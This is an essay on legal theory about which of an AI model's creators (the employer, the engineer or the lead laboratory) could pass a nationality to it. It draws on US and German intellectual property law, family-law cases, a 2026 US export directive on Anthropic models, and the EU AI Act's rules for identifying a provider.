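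An AI system has no genetic parents, so it could never inherit a nationality under a rule of literal blood descent. Dumbrava's original proposal would stop basing nationality on parentage, and his provisional version changes how long an inherited nationality lasts rather than who counts as a parent. Of these positions, only Bauböck's could let an AI system inherit a nationality from its makers, because it relies on legal parentage, which legislatures define and have already extended beyond genes.

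Bauböck's reasons concern human families, however, and do not necessarily apply to AI systems. A small child needs its parents' nationality because it depends on them and has to live where they live. An AI system might not depend on its makers in that way once they had finished it. A legislature could call a company the system's legal parent, but if the company had no continuing duties towards the system, much of the reason a child needs a parent's nationality would be missing.

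## Choosing the employer over the engineer

Copyright and patent law already settle whether a company or its employee counts as the maker of something. Under American law, the company is the author of a work that an employee creates as part of the job, but the employee is the inventor of anything he or she invents there.

### Authors and inventors

Copyright normally belongs at first to a work's author. But when a programmer writes software as part of her job, her employer "is considered the author" under the statute in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, because anything an employee produces within the scope of the job is a work made for hire. Some commissioned works, such as a contribution to a film, also count if both sides agree to this in writing. The copyright belongs to the company from the start, so the programmer has none to hand over. She and the company can sign an agreement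 that gives her the rights, but the company is still the author.

A freelancer who sells a copyright can usually take it back after thirty-five years, whatever she agreed to in the contract, and her widower and children can do so if she has died. The statute excludes works made for hire, so an employee has no such right.

In patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, and the patent names that person even when the employer owns it. The employer has to get its rights from the inventor by contract, and a badly worded contract can leave it with less than it expected.

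Stanford University learned this in *Bd. of Trust. of Leland Stanford v. Roche Sys* (2011), usually known as *Stanford v. Roche*. Mark Holodniy, a researcher there, had agreed to assign his inventions to the university. He then went to learn a technique at Cetus, a small Californian company, where he signed a confidentiality agreement that assigned his rights to Cetus immediately, rather than promising to assign them later. While working with Cetus, he helped devise a way to measure the amount of HIV in blood, and Stanford patented it. Roche, which had bought this part of Cetus's business, sold test kits, and Stanford sued.

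Roche replied that it was a co-owner through Holodniy's agreement with Cetus (Faegre Drinker, 2011). Stanford answered that the federal government had helped fund the research, so the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which covers such inventions, gave the university a stronger claim than its researcher. The Supreme Court rejected this argument seven to two. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Act only let universities keep rights they had already obtained. He restated the rule that "inventors own their inventions" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2011), so employing the inventor is not enough to own the invention. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, was troubled that one person could sign away an invention the public had paid for. A commentary on Mondaq suggests that Stanford might have won if its own form had assigned the rights immediately.

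The German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965) also starts with the person who made the work: "the author is the creator of the work", with no general exception for employees. Authors can insist on being named and can object to distortions of their work. A painter who has sold a canvas can require the buyer to let her see it so she can copy it, unless the buyer has a good reason to refuse. German companies can still run software businesses because, for computer programs, the Act gives the employer all the economic rights unless the contract provides otherwise.

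| Law | Who counts as the maker | Who normally controls an employee's work |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright | The employer | The employer, by statute |
| US patents | The human inventor | The employer, by contract |
| German copyright in software | The human author | The employer, by statute |

The company usually ends up in control in all three cases, but only American copyright law also denies the employee recognition as the maker. A legislature can therefore recognise who made a thing without giving that person control of it. Similarly, a mother who loses custody of her child has no say over where it lives, but the child keeps the nationality it got from her.

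For an AI system, this means State B could count the principal engineer, its citizen, as a creator without giving her any power over the company's model. The separation would be less clean than it is for patents, where naming an inventor places no demands on anyone. State B might offer the system consular help as its new national or claim jurisdiction over what the system does abroad, and the company could reasonably regard either as interference.

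### How far the engineer resembles the married mother

The employer-only rule has the same structure as the father-only rule, and the work-made-for-hire doctrine resembles coverture because it absorbs the engineer's authorship into the employer's. The justifications are also similar. The model gets a single nationality, officials have only one party to look up, and states have fewer conflicts to resolve. A defender could also adapt Justice McKenna's argument from *Mackenzie v. Hare* and say that the engineer signed her contract voluntarily, knowing its legal consequences.

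That argument is better here than it was in 1915, because the employer-only rule treats all employees alike, whereas the law then penalised women but not men for marrying foreigners. An engineer is also paid for her work, and she can resign and start her own company, whose nationality would then count. A married mother had no comparable way to make her own nationality count.

The biggest difference is that engineers are not a subordinated class. Nobody has barred them from voting or owning property for writing software, and the people who train large models are among the best-paid employees in the world. Some do depend heavily on their employers. If State A lets a foreign engineer stay only while a particular company employs her, she may have to leave the country if she loses her job, which is a little like the position of a wife whose residence permit depends on her husband's. But State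 A's immigration law creates that dependence, and a descent rule for AI systems would not make it worse.

A family and a company also differ in practical ways. A child usually has two parents, and officials can identify them at the birth. A model may have hundreds of engineers, some of whom leave before the main training run while others arrive a week before release. The company is there throughout, pays for the electricity, and is the party a court can order to compensate people the model has harmed.

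### The four tests

The employer-only rule does well on relevance because its reasons for choosing the company all concern what a creator did or owes. The company decided to build the model, paid for it and can answer for it. The rule's one weakness is that companies currently owe nothing to their models. If a legislature says it chose the company because of the company's responsibilities to the system, it has to create those responsibilities.

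Having too many engineers to count is a good reason to choose the employer when four hundred people each did a little, but it is a weaker reason in the running case, where one engineer did more than any other person. Patent offices already limit the number of inventors by counting only those who conceived the invention and leaving out those who merely helped. Building a model involves contributions from more people than inventing a blood test, so the lists would be longer and the disputes worse. Still, a state could count the company automatically and let a principal engineer qualify by filing a sworn statement, with the company's records as evidence. The unmarried American father in *Nguyen v. INS* had a comparable option.

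The rule also doesn't guarantee a single nationality, because states disagree about what makes a company theirs. Suppose the developer is registered in State D and has its head office in State E. If D goes by head office and E by place of registration, neither state regards the company as its own, and the model gets no nationality. If D goes by place of registration and E by head office, both do, and the model gets two nationalities.

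That is already a problem of effect, in addition to the statelessness that follows if State A refuses to recognise AI systems. A badly drafted rule could also bring back dependent nationality. If a model's nationality followed its company's "for the time being", as a wife's followed her husband's under the British Act of 1870, a merger could change it. A legislature can avoid this by fixing the nationality when the model is made.

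The employer-only rule passes the test of standing fairly easily, at least for the engineer. She may be annoyed that her country has no tie to something she spent four years on, but the law has not ranked her below anyone as a citizen or a parent. So the rule is not arbitrary in the way the father-only rule was. Its faults are that it fits some cases loosely and, without a good fallback, could leave a system stateless.

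### What a contract cannot settle

The engineer's consent settles only her own complaint. She can sell her own claims to the company, but not those of the AI system, which the comparison assumes is someone else. Egypt's argument that a woman who marries a foreigner accepts his nationality for her children had the same flaw, because the children had not agreed to this. The judges in Mark Benner's case likewise treated the citizenship at stake as his, not his mother's.

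The strength of this reply depends on why the state recognised the system. If legislators think the system has interests of its own, they have to ask what a second nationality would do for it, and an employment contract does not settle that question. If they granted it a status purely for administrative convenience, as the pragmatic view of Leibo and colleagues allows, there may be no third party to consider, and the contract is a good answer.

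Courts have faced a human version of the problem, in which one party planned a child and paid another to carry it. Anna Johnson, a nurse, agreed to carry a fetus for its genetic parents, Mark and Crispina Calvert, for $10,000, but then sought to keep the baby. Both women had a claim to be the mother, Calvert through genetics and Johnson through childbirth. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that California's highest court chose Crispina Calvert, the woman who had intended to bring about the birth of a child and raise it as her own.

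An intention test seems to favour the company only in part. The company set out to create the model, and it hired the engineer as the Calverts hired Johnson. But the court's test also required an intention to raise the child, and a company that plans to rent out a model for eighteen months and then replace it does not intend to raise it.

Justice Joyce Kennard argued in her dissent in the Supreme Court of California's *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993) that the court should ask what was best for the child. She traced the argument for rewarding whoever first had the idea of a child to intellectual property law, and objected that children are not property. Her objection also applies to using copyright and patent law here. Those laws show that a legislature can separate recognition from control, but they can't show which creator should pass on a nationality, because they allocate rights *over* a thing,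 and a nationality belongs to whoever holds it.

### The company as guardian and owner

If the company is the system's only legal parent, it ought to have a parent's duties. Family law gives some idea of what those duties might be and how badly they would fit this case.

In New York, parents and guardians neglect a child under eighteen if the child is harmed, or is in imminent danger of harm, because they fail to take minimal care in providing food, clothing, shelter, education or supervision. For a model, the nearest equivalents of food and shelter are electricity and computing power, so a company might have to keep an unprofitable model running. If a training method caused a model lasting distress, using it might be abuse. New York also bars children under fourteen from most work. Applied literally, that rule would stop a model finished in 2026 from serving paying customers until 2040.

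Nobody would enact the last of these. Companies, which are fictional persons, never come of age. Humans do because they mature slowly, but a model may not. A legislature would have to write new duties, perhaps to preserve a retired model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model again) or to pay for independent welfare checks.

Parents also have duties to people outside the family. In *Nolechek v. Gesuale*, a father had let his sixteen-year-old son ride a motorcycle without a licence, and the boy died when he hit a steel cable. The father sued the man who had put the cable there. New York's highest court held that a parent has a duty to protect other people from a child's careless use of a dangerous instrument. Chesterman's main practical worry about AI personhood was that companies could make a model a legal person and then leave its victims to collect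 from it. Companies could not do this if they had the same duty for their models that parents have for their children.

The harder problem is that the proposed guardian is also the owner. Parents have conflicts of interest too, and the law guards against some of them. Since 1939, for instance, California has protected part of child actors' earnings from their parents. But most parents do not make their living by selling their children's work, and none may sell the child. A company would be deciding whether to claim a nationality that might make its system harder to retrain, sell or delete. UNHCR lists fathers' refusal to complete the paperwork among the ways children become stateless. A company would often have a financial reason to refuse, and under an employer-only rule nobody else could claim a nationality for the system. The company could go further by registering itself in a state that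 recognises no AI systems.

If a state recognises a model as what Alexander and colleagues call a non-fictional person, the company can no longer own it, so one could object that the conflict disappears on its own. This is partly right, but it also removes the most natural argument for the employer-only rule, that the model belongs to the company. And the company would still own the servers the model runs on, so it would keep most of an owner's power.

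Counting the engineer as well would give the system a second route to a nationality, one the company does not control. But she is not disinterested either, since engineers often hold shares in their employers, and she may not want to be its guardian. A court could instead appoint an independent guardian to handle the application. Salib and Goldstein (2026) would go further and let AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring claims themselves, as companies do. They propose this mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe for humans. A system with these rights could take its own case to a nationality office, though someone would still have to decide which of its creators counted.

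### The US directive of June 2026

An employer and its engineer can have different nationalities for years without anyone noticing. At Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, the difference began to matter on the evening of 12 June 2026.

That day the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*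 (2026) reported this from a copy of the letter. The government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called this bypass narrow and no cause for a recall in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

American law has long recognised that a company can "export" something to an employee in the same office. Under the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The bureau's guidance, *Deemed exports*, exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents of the United States.

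This exemption matters because some accounts treated the directive as a simple ban on non-citizens. In Verfassungsblog's *Banned From the Future* (2026), Gilad Abiri and Dimitry Kochenov wrote that the test was whether someone was "a citizen or an alien", and imagined Chinese and Indian engineers shut out of models they had helped to build. Some foreign engineers probably were shut out, but not all. Rumours spread that the prominent researcher Andrej Karpathy could not use his own employer's models, but he had a green card and was exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful*.

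On 26 June, a second letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for "Anthropic's foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export controls. After Anthropic had trained a new safeguard against the reported technique, a third letter on 30 June ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored general access the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

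No court decided whether the first letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued but dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The letter's legality was in serious doubt. Mayer Brown notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software is not an export.

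The directive treated the models as technology and did not address any nationality of their own, but it shows that a government can treat a company's employees according to their own nationality rather than the company's. For two weeks, a French researcher needed a licence to use Mythos 5 even if she worked for an American company. A state that insists on this difference can hardly claim that an engineer takes on her employer's nationality, so it would need another reason for an employer-only rule.

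Security is a possible reason for the employer-only rule. A government that is nervous about foreigners using a powerful model will be more nervous about the model itself having a foreign nationality. In 1974, West German judges thought the state's wish for undivided loyalty was a poor reason to deny a child its mother's citizenship. The worry is more serious for a model that can search the world's banks for software flaws, but the employer-only rule does little about it. State A cannot stop State B from granting the model State B's nationality, and A can control who uses the model whatever the model's nationality. Abiri and Kochenov's broader criticism also applies here. They argue that the danger lies in what a model can do, not in the nationality of the person using it. A person's nationality is a poor proxy for that danger, and there is no obvious reason why a model's would be a better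 one.

### Counting only the engineer

An engineer-only rule would reverse the choice, so in the running case the model would be a national of State B alone. American patent law gives this rule some support, since it recognises only human inventors, however much their employers spent. The idea that companies act only through people also gives it some support.

The rule satisfies the first half of the test of relevance, because the engineer did make the model. It does badly on the second half, which concerns what a creator owes, because once she resigns she has no duties to the model and probably no access to it. The rule is also a poor fit. If only human beings can make things, that is a reason to count everyone who made a substantial part of the model, and the rule would have to pick one of them or give the model a dozen nationalities. It also ignores the company's decision to build the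 model and its spending on chips, without which the engineer would have had nothing to train. The rule raises little concern about standing, because leaving out a company demeans nobody.

Its worst effect might be on engineers. A company that wanted its model to have no foreign nationality could stop hiring foreigners, or keep them off the most important work. After June 2026, it is easy to imagine a government encouraging this. Any rule that automatically passes on an engineer's nationality creates some of the same incentive, even if it also counts the company.

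A fallback rule would create less of it. The model would take the company's nationality, and would take the engineer's only if it would otherwise have none. Leaving aside the partner laboratory, the three rules give the following results.

| Which states recognise the model | Employer-only | Engineer-only | Employer, with the engineer as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A |
| A only | A | None | A |
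| B only | None | B | B |

West Germany and Italy once had similar fallbacks for married mothers, which were inadequate because a mother was entitled to equality with the father. An engineer has no such claim to equality with her employer, so a fallback may well be enough for her, unless the system itself has an interest in holding both nationalities.

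## Choosing the lead laboratory over its collaborators

An engineer's contract normally names her employer, so officials applying an employer-only rule can look up who the employer is. The lead laboratory may be harder to identify. When several organisations build a model together, one may supply the training text, another the computers and a third the money, and each can plausibly claim to be the lead.

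### Two joint models

BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, came out of BigScience, a year-long collaboration of over a thousand researchers from some seventy countries. Working groups of volunteers chose much of the training text, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The training code was adapted from software by two American companies, Nvidia and Microsoft. Training ran from March to July 2022 on a public supercomputer near Paris, using computing time worth about €3 million from French research agencies. Members of the collaboration later trained a version that followed instructions better. Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, did much of the organising.

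Latam-GPT followed in February 2026. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinated the work of more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) instead reports that Chile presented the model with fifteen other countries. The larger count of countries probably includes supporters that did not help build the model. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* reports that the training text included court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. CENIA and CAF, a regional development bank, paid the $550,000 cost. The first training ran on Amazon's cloud, and IntelliNews reports that later versions will run on a $4.5 million supercomputer at the University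 of Tarapacá in northern Chile.

Meta, an American company, also contributed a great deal before the project began. Latam-GPT has the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3.1. Using an architecture would not normally require Meta's permission, but CENIA's model card carries the notice "Built with Llama" and places the model under Meta's licence, so the project almost certainly started from weights that Meta had already trained. AlgeriaTech's *A Continent Builds Its Own AI* is therefore probably wrong to call the model "created entirely within Latin America".

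By a rough calculation, the Latin American training of Latam-GPT used about 2 per cent as much computing as Meta's training of Llama 3.1. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. Both models have 70 billion weights, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while AlgeriaTech reports just over 300 billion for Latam-GPT.

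Different ways of identifying the lead therefore give different answers.

| What makes a participant the lead | BLOOM | Latam-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Money | French public agencies, for the computing | CENIA and CAF |
| Hardware | A French public supercomputer | Amazon at first, a Chilean university later |
| Name on the release | BigScience | CENIA, with a credit to Meta's Llama |
| Coordination | Mainly Hugging Face | CENIA |
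| Share of the work | Nobody in particular | Meta, if computing is the measure |

Chile has a good claim to have led Latam-GPT. *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), published by the national promotion site Marca Chile, calls the project collaborative but "led by Chile". A state that decided nationality by computing alone would still treat the model as American.

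BLOOM's nationality is harder to determine. Hugging Face's coordination suggests the United States, and the supercomputer used for training suggests France. BigScience, the name on the release, never incorporated and so had no nationality to pass on.

Some joint projects avoid the problem. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for European Portuguese and lists only Portuguese institutions as affiliations. If those institutions were its only creators, the model would be Portuguese whichever of them led.

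### How the European Union identifies a provider

The EU's AI Act makes a "provider" responsible for each general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market "under its own name or trademark".

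The name a model is released under therefore matters more than who did the work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company that markets a model it had another company develop as the provider, even if it wrote none of the code. If a consortium puts a model on the market, the provider is usually its coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. This is probably the closest current law comes to a lead-laboratory rule.

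The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers.

The Commission thinks a company that modifies somebody else's model should become the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or large-scale risks. One indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

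Suppose a laboratory trained a model with 3×10^24 operations, the individual calculations by which developers measure computing. A third of that is 1×10^24.

- A modification that uses 1.2×10^24 operations, or 40 per cent of the original, passes the threshold. The company that made it becomes a provider.
- A modification that uses 0.9×10^24 operations, or 30 per cent, does not.

The answer can change if the second company does not know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then replace the original's figure with a fixed one. For a model of this size, that would normally be 10^23 operations, the amount above which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose. A third of that is about 3.3×10^22, and the smaller modification easily exceeds it. For models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", the fixed figure is 10^25. The Commission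 in effect assumes that the original was as small as a model of its class is likely to be. This is cautious, but a company's status can then depend on what another company chooses to disclose.

CENIA would fall far short of the EU threshold, since its training used about 2 per cent of the original's computing. That estimate assumes 300 billion training tokens, a figure that comes from a minor site and may be too low. But even if the project trained once on all 8 terabytes of text it processed, or roughly 2 trillion tokens, the share would be about 13 per cent. Although CENIA coordinated the project and released the model, it would probably not count as a provider in the EU on the threshold alone.

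That result is understandable, because the European Commission meant the threshold to spare most companies. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Those that do must document only their own changes and new data, and the original provider remains responsible for its own model. EU law thus divides duties among several parties, which *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A lead-laboratory rule would count only one of these parties.

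### What a threshold changes, and what it misses

A threshold based on contribution is much easier to defend than a rule based on status, even if the threshold is set slightly badly. Botswana's law barred Unity Dow from passing citizenship to her younger children because she was a married woman, and doing more of the parenting would not have changed that. A company below the EU's threshold, by contrast, can cross it by training the model for longer. The same threshold applies to every company, and several companies that modify a model in turn can all cross it.

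The threshold still excludes many contributions. Text, code and organisation do not count by themselves, so the Peruvian librarians would get no credit for their records. A partner that trains a model on the original provider's behalf also gets no credit, however much computing it uses, because the Commission treats that training as the provider's own development.

The amount of computing also doesn't indicate what kind of change a company made. Developers can use a small fraction of the original computing to turn a model that only continues a text into a helpful assistant. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative from Hacker and Holweg, who sort modifications by type. They count a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or minor retraining as insubstantial, and heavier retraining or training on feedback from humans or other AI systems as substantial.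 Their approach comes closer to what matters, but officials would have to decide when retraining stops being minor.

The Commission admits that the amount of computing is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but defends using it because it is fairly easy to estimate. The Commission has a better reason for relying on a proxy than Wilbur Carr had for guessing about children, since nobody can look up a model's generality the way officials could look up where a child lived.

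But estimating the figure is easier for the developer than for a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators have no independent technical way to verify the computing that companies report or to find out whether they disclosed every training run. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update a threshold dating from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The one-third test avoids this problem when the original model's computing is known, because its threshold rises as models grow.

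Copying the fraction into nationality law could also leave some models with no nationality. If a state counted as creators only organisations that did more than a third of the total work, at most two could qualify. If three laboratories shared the work equally, none would qualify.

### Measuring each stage's effect

A better measure might look at what each participant's work did to the finished model. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a paper first posted in 2025, propose one for the stages of a model's development. They ask how the model would have behaved if a given stage had never happened:

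effect of a stage = performance of the actual model − performance of the model without that stage

The obvious way to find out is to train the model again and skip the stage, which for a large model could cost millions. Their method estimates the answer from records of the original training:

1. For each step in the stage, take the change that it made to the model's weights.
2. Estimate how the later steps enlarged, shrank or redirected that change.
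3. Estimate how much the remaining difference affects the model's performance on a particular example.
4. Add up the effects of all the steps in the stage.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to read handwritten digits, removed every 4 from the training data, and then put a single 4 back at one step. The method correctly identified that step as the one that helped the model recognise 4s. They also retrained several models without particular stages and compared the results with their estimates. The average correlation was about 0.95 for the digits, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the stage, for a model that detects toxic comments, and from 0.55 to 0.84 for one that classifies photographs of faces.

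These are good results for small and medium-sized models, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method will work on large ones. The error bound they prove grows exponentially with the number of training steps after the stage begins, so the method is most reliable for late stages. For Latam-GPT, it would measure CENIA's final training best and Meta's early training worst. It also needs detailed training logs, which the earlier laboratory may have deleted or may refuse to share.

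Even perfect measurements might not identify a principal creator. The method gives a separate answer for each thing a model does. Meta's training might matter most for arithmetic and CENIA's for Chilean slang, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each. Several laboratories may also share one stage, so a stage's effect cannot always be credited to a single institution. Finally, more than one contribution can be indispensable. A child would not exist if either parent had been absent, so asking what would have happened without each of them cannot show which is the principal parent.

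Economists have a standard way to divide credit in such cases, called the Shapley value. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order of joining. Two parents who are both indispensable get half the credit each. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, adapt the idea to AI image generators, dividing credit among the training images, the base model, the fine-tuning and the prompts.

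Shi and colleagues also give more weight to contributions closer to the finished image. With their settings, a contribution one stage before the last keeps about 90 per cent of its value. If an earlier laboratory had 52 points and a later one 48, this weighting would reduce the earlier laboratory's score to about 47 and make the later one the principal creator. They picked the settings to match people's judgements about who deserved credit, which is reasonable for sharing out revenue. But if a legislature adopted such a formula, its choice of weights would partly determine which laboratory was the principal creator.

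Credit for data is no more settled. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, call the problem of tracing a model's output to its training data "still largely unsolved", and argue that writers, publishers and AI companies want such different things from a solution that no single method could satisfy them all. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have built a model that can trace its outputs to similar training data. Such tracing might help a Colombian textbook publisher show that its books mattered, but it would not rank the publisher against the laboratory that trained the model.

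These methods are more promising for excluding trivial contributors than for ranking serious ones. If a partner's work made almost no difference to anything the model does, a state could fairly decline to call that partner a creator.

### The four tests

Whether the lead-laboratory rule passes the test of relevance depends on how a state defines the lead. A coordinator that planned the project, maintains the model and is responsible for harm qualifies because of its work and obligations. Having its name on the release is a weaker reason. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by rebranding it. That makes sense for product safety, because customers rely on the brand, but it can apply to a company that did not help create the system.

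The rule is a worse fit than the employer-only rule. A project usually has far fewer partner laboratories than engineers, and the laboratories normally sign an agreement that lists them, so counting two or three would not be hard. The rule also assumes that each project has a lead. Latam-GPT had one, at least on the Latin American side, but the work on BLOOM was spread so widely that choosing any lead would have been somewhat artificial.

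The rule could also seriously affect the system, because states may disagree about who led. Suppose, in the running case, the company in State A did most of the computing and the partner laboratory in State C paid most of the costs. If A identifies the lead by money and C by computing, each state names the other's organisation and the system has no nationality. If they swap definitions, each state names its own organisation and the system has two nationalities.

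The question of standing is harder to decide here than it was for engineers. IntelliNews describes Latam-GPT as an attempt to reduce the region's dependence on American and Chinese technology. If computing power decides who leads, laboratories in countries with few advanced chips will nearly always come second, and the law will keep recording them as helpers. But their disadvantage comes from a shortage of money and hardware, not from a law that ranks them below other laboratories, and giving the model Chilean nationality would not get Chile more chips.

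The rule is therefore not arbitrary in the way the father-only rule was, as long as a state defines the lead by work or responsibility. It is still harder to justify than choosing an employer over its engineers, because it leaves out organisations that are easy to identify and may have done nearly as much as the lead.

### Five rules for one model

The table below uses the running case of the company from State A, the engineer from State B and the partner laboratory from State C. It assumes that all three states recognise the model and adopt the same rule.

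Two of the rules are new. Under a closest-connection rule, the model takes the nationality of the creator's state with the strongest continuing tie to it, judged by who runs it, maintains it and is responsible for it. If that state refuses, the model takes the nationality of the next closest creator's state that will accept it. The Hague Convention of 1930 uses a similar test to decide which nationality counts when a person with two nationalities is in a third country. A no-transmission rule treats the creators equally by letting none of them pass on a nationality.

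| Rule | Nationalities | Creators excluded | The model has none if | Easiest manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer only | One: A | The engineer and the partner laboratory | A does not recognise AI systems | The company registers in a state that suits it |
| Lead laboratory only | One: A or C | The engineer and whichever organisation did not lead | The lead's state refuses, or A and C each name the other's organisation | The partners agree on a convenient lead |
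| Any creator | Three: A, B and C | None | A, B and C all refuse | The company adds a partner for its nationality, or avoids hiring foreigners |
| Closest connection, with fallback | One: probably A | The other creators, unless the fallback applies | A, B and C all refuse | The company moves the model's operations before officials decide |
| No transmission | None | All of them | Always, unless a state grants one by another route | The owner shops for a state that will register the model |

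If State A recognises no AI systems, the lead-laboratory rule leaves the model with no nationality when the company led, just as the employer-only rule does. The closest-connection rule gives it the nationality of B or C, probably C's if the partner laboratory helps to maintain it. This rule protects against statelessness as well as the any-creator rule does, but the two differ in how many nationalities they produce and how much they leave to officials.

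The any-creator rule is simple with three creators, but applied to every researcher who worked on BLOOM, it could have produced some seventy nationalities and given as many governments a possible claim to jurisdiction over the model. A state would need to define "a substantial part" strictly enough to prevent that, but not so strictly that three equal partners all fail to qualify. The rule also encourages token contributions. A company that wanted State D's nationality for its model could bring in a laboratory there for a month, much as a shipowner chooses to register a ship in Panama.

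Closest connection is harder to fake, because officials can look at several ties together and discount any arranged for the occasion. But the result is uncertain, because two states may weigh the same ties differently. They would need a shared procedure or an agreed tribunal to be sure of reaching a single answer. They would also need to agree on when to judge the connection. If officials judged it afresh each year, a model could change nationality whenever its company moved the work to a cheaper country. Judging it once, at release, would prevent this, but some models would then keep the nationality of a laboratory that had stopped maintaining them.
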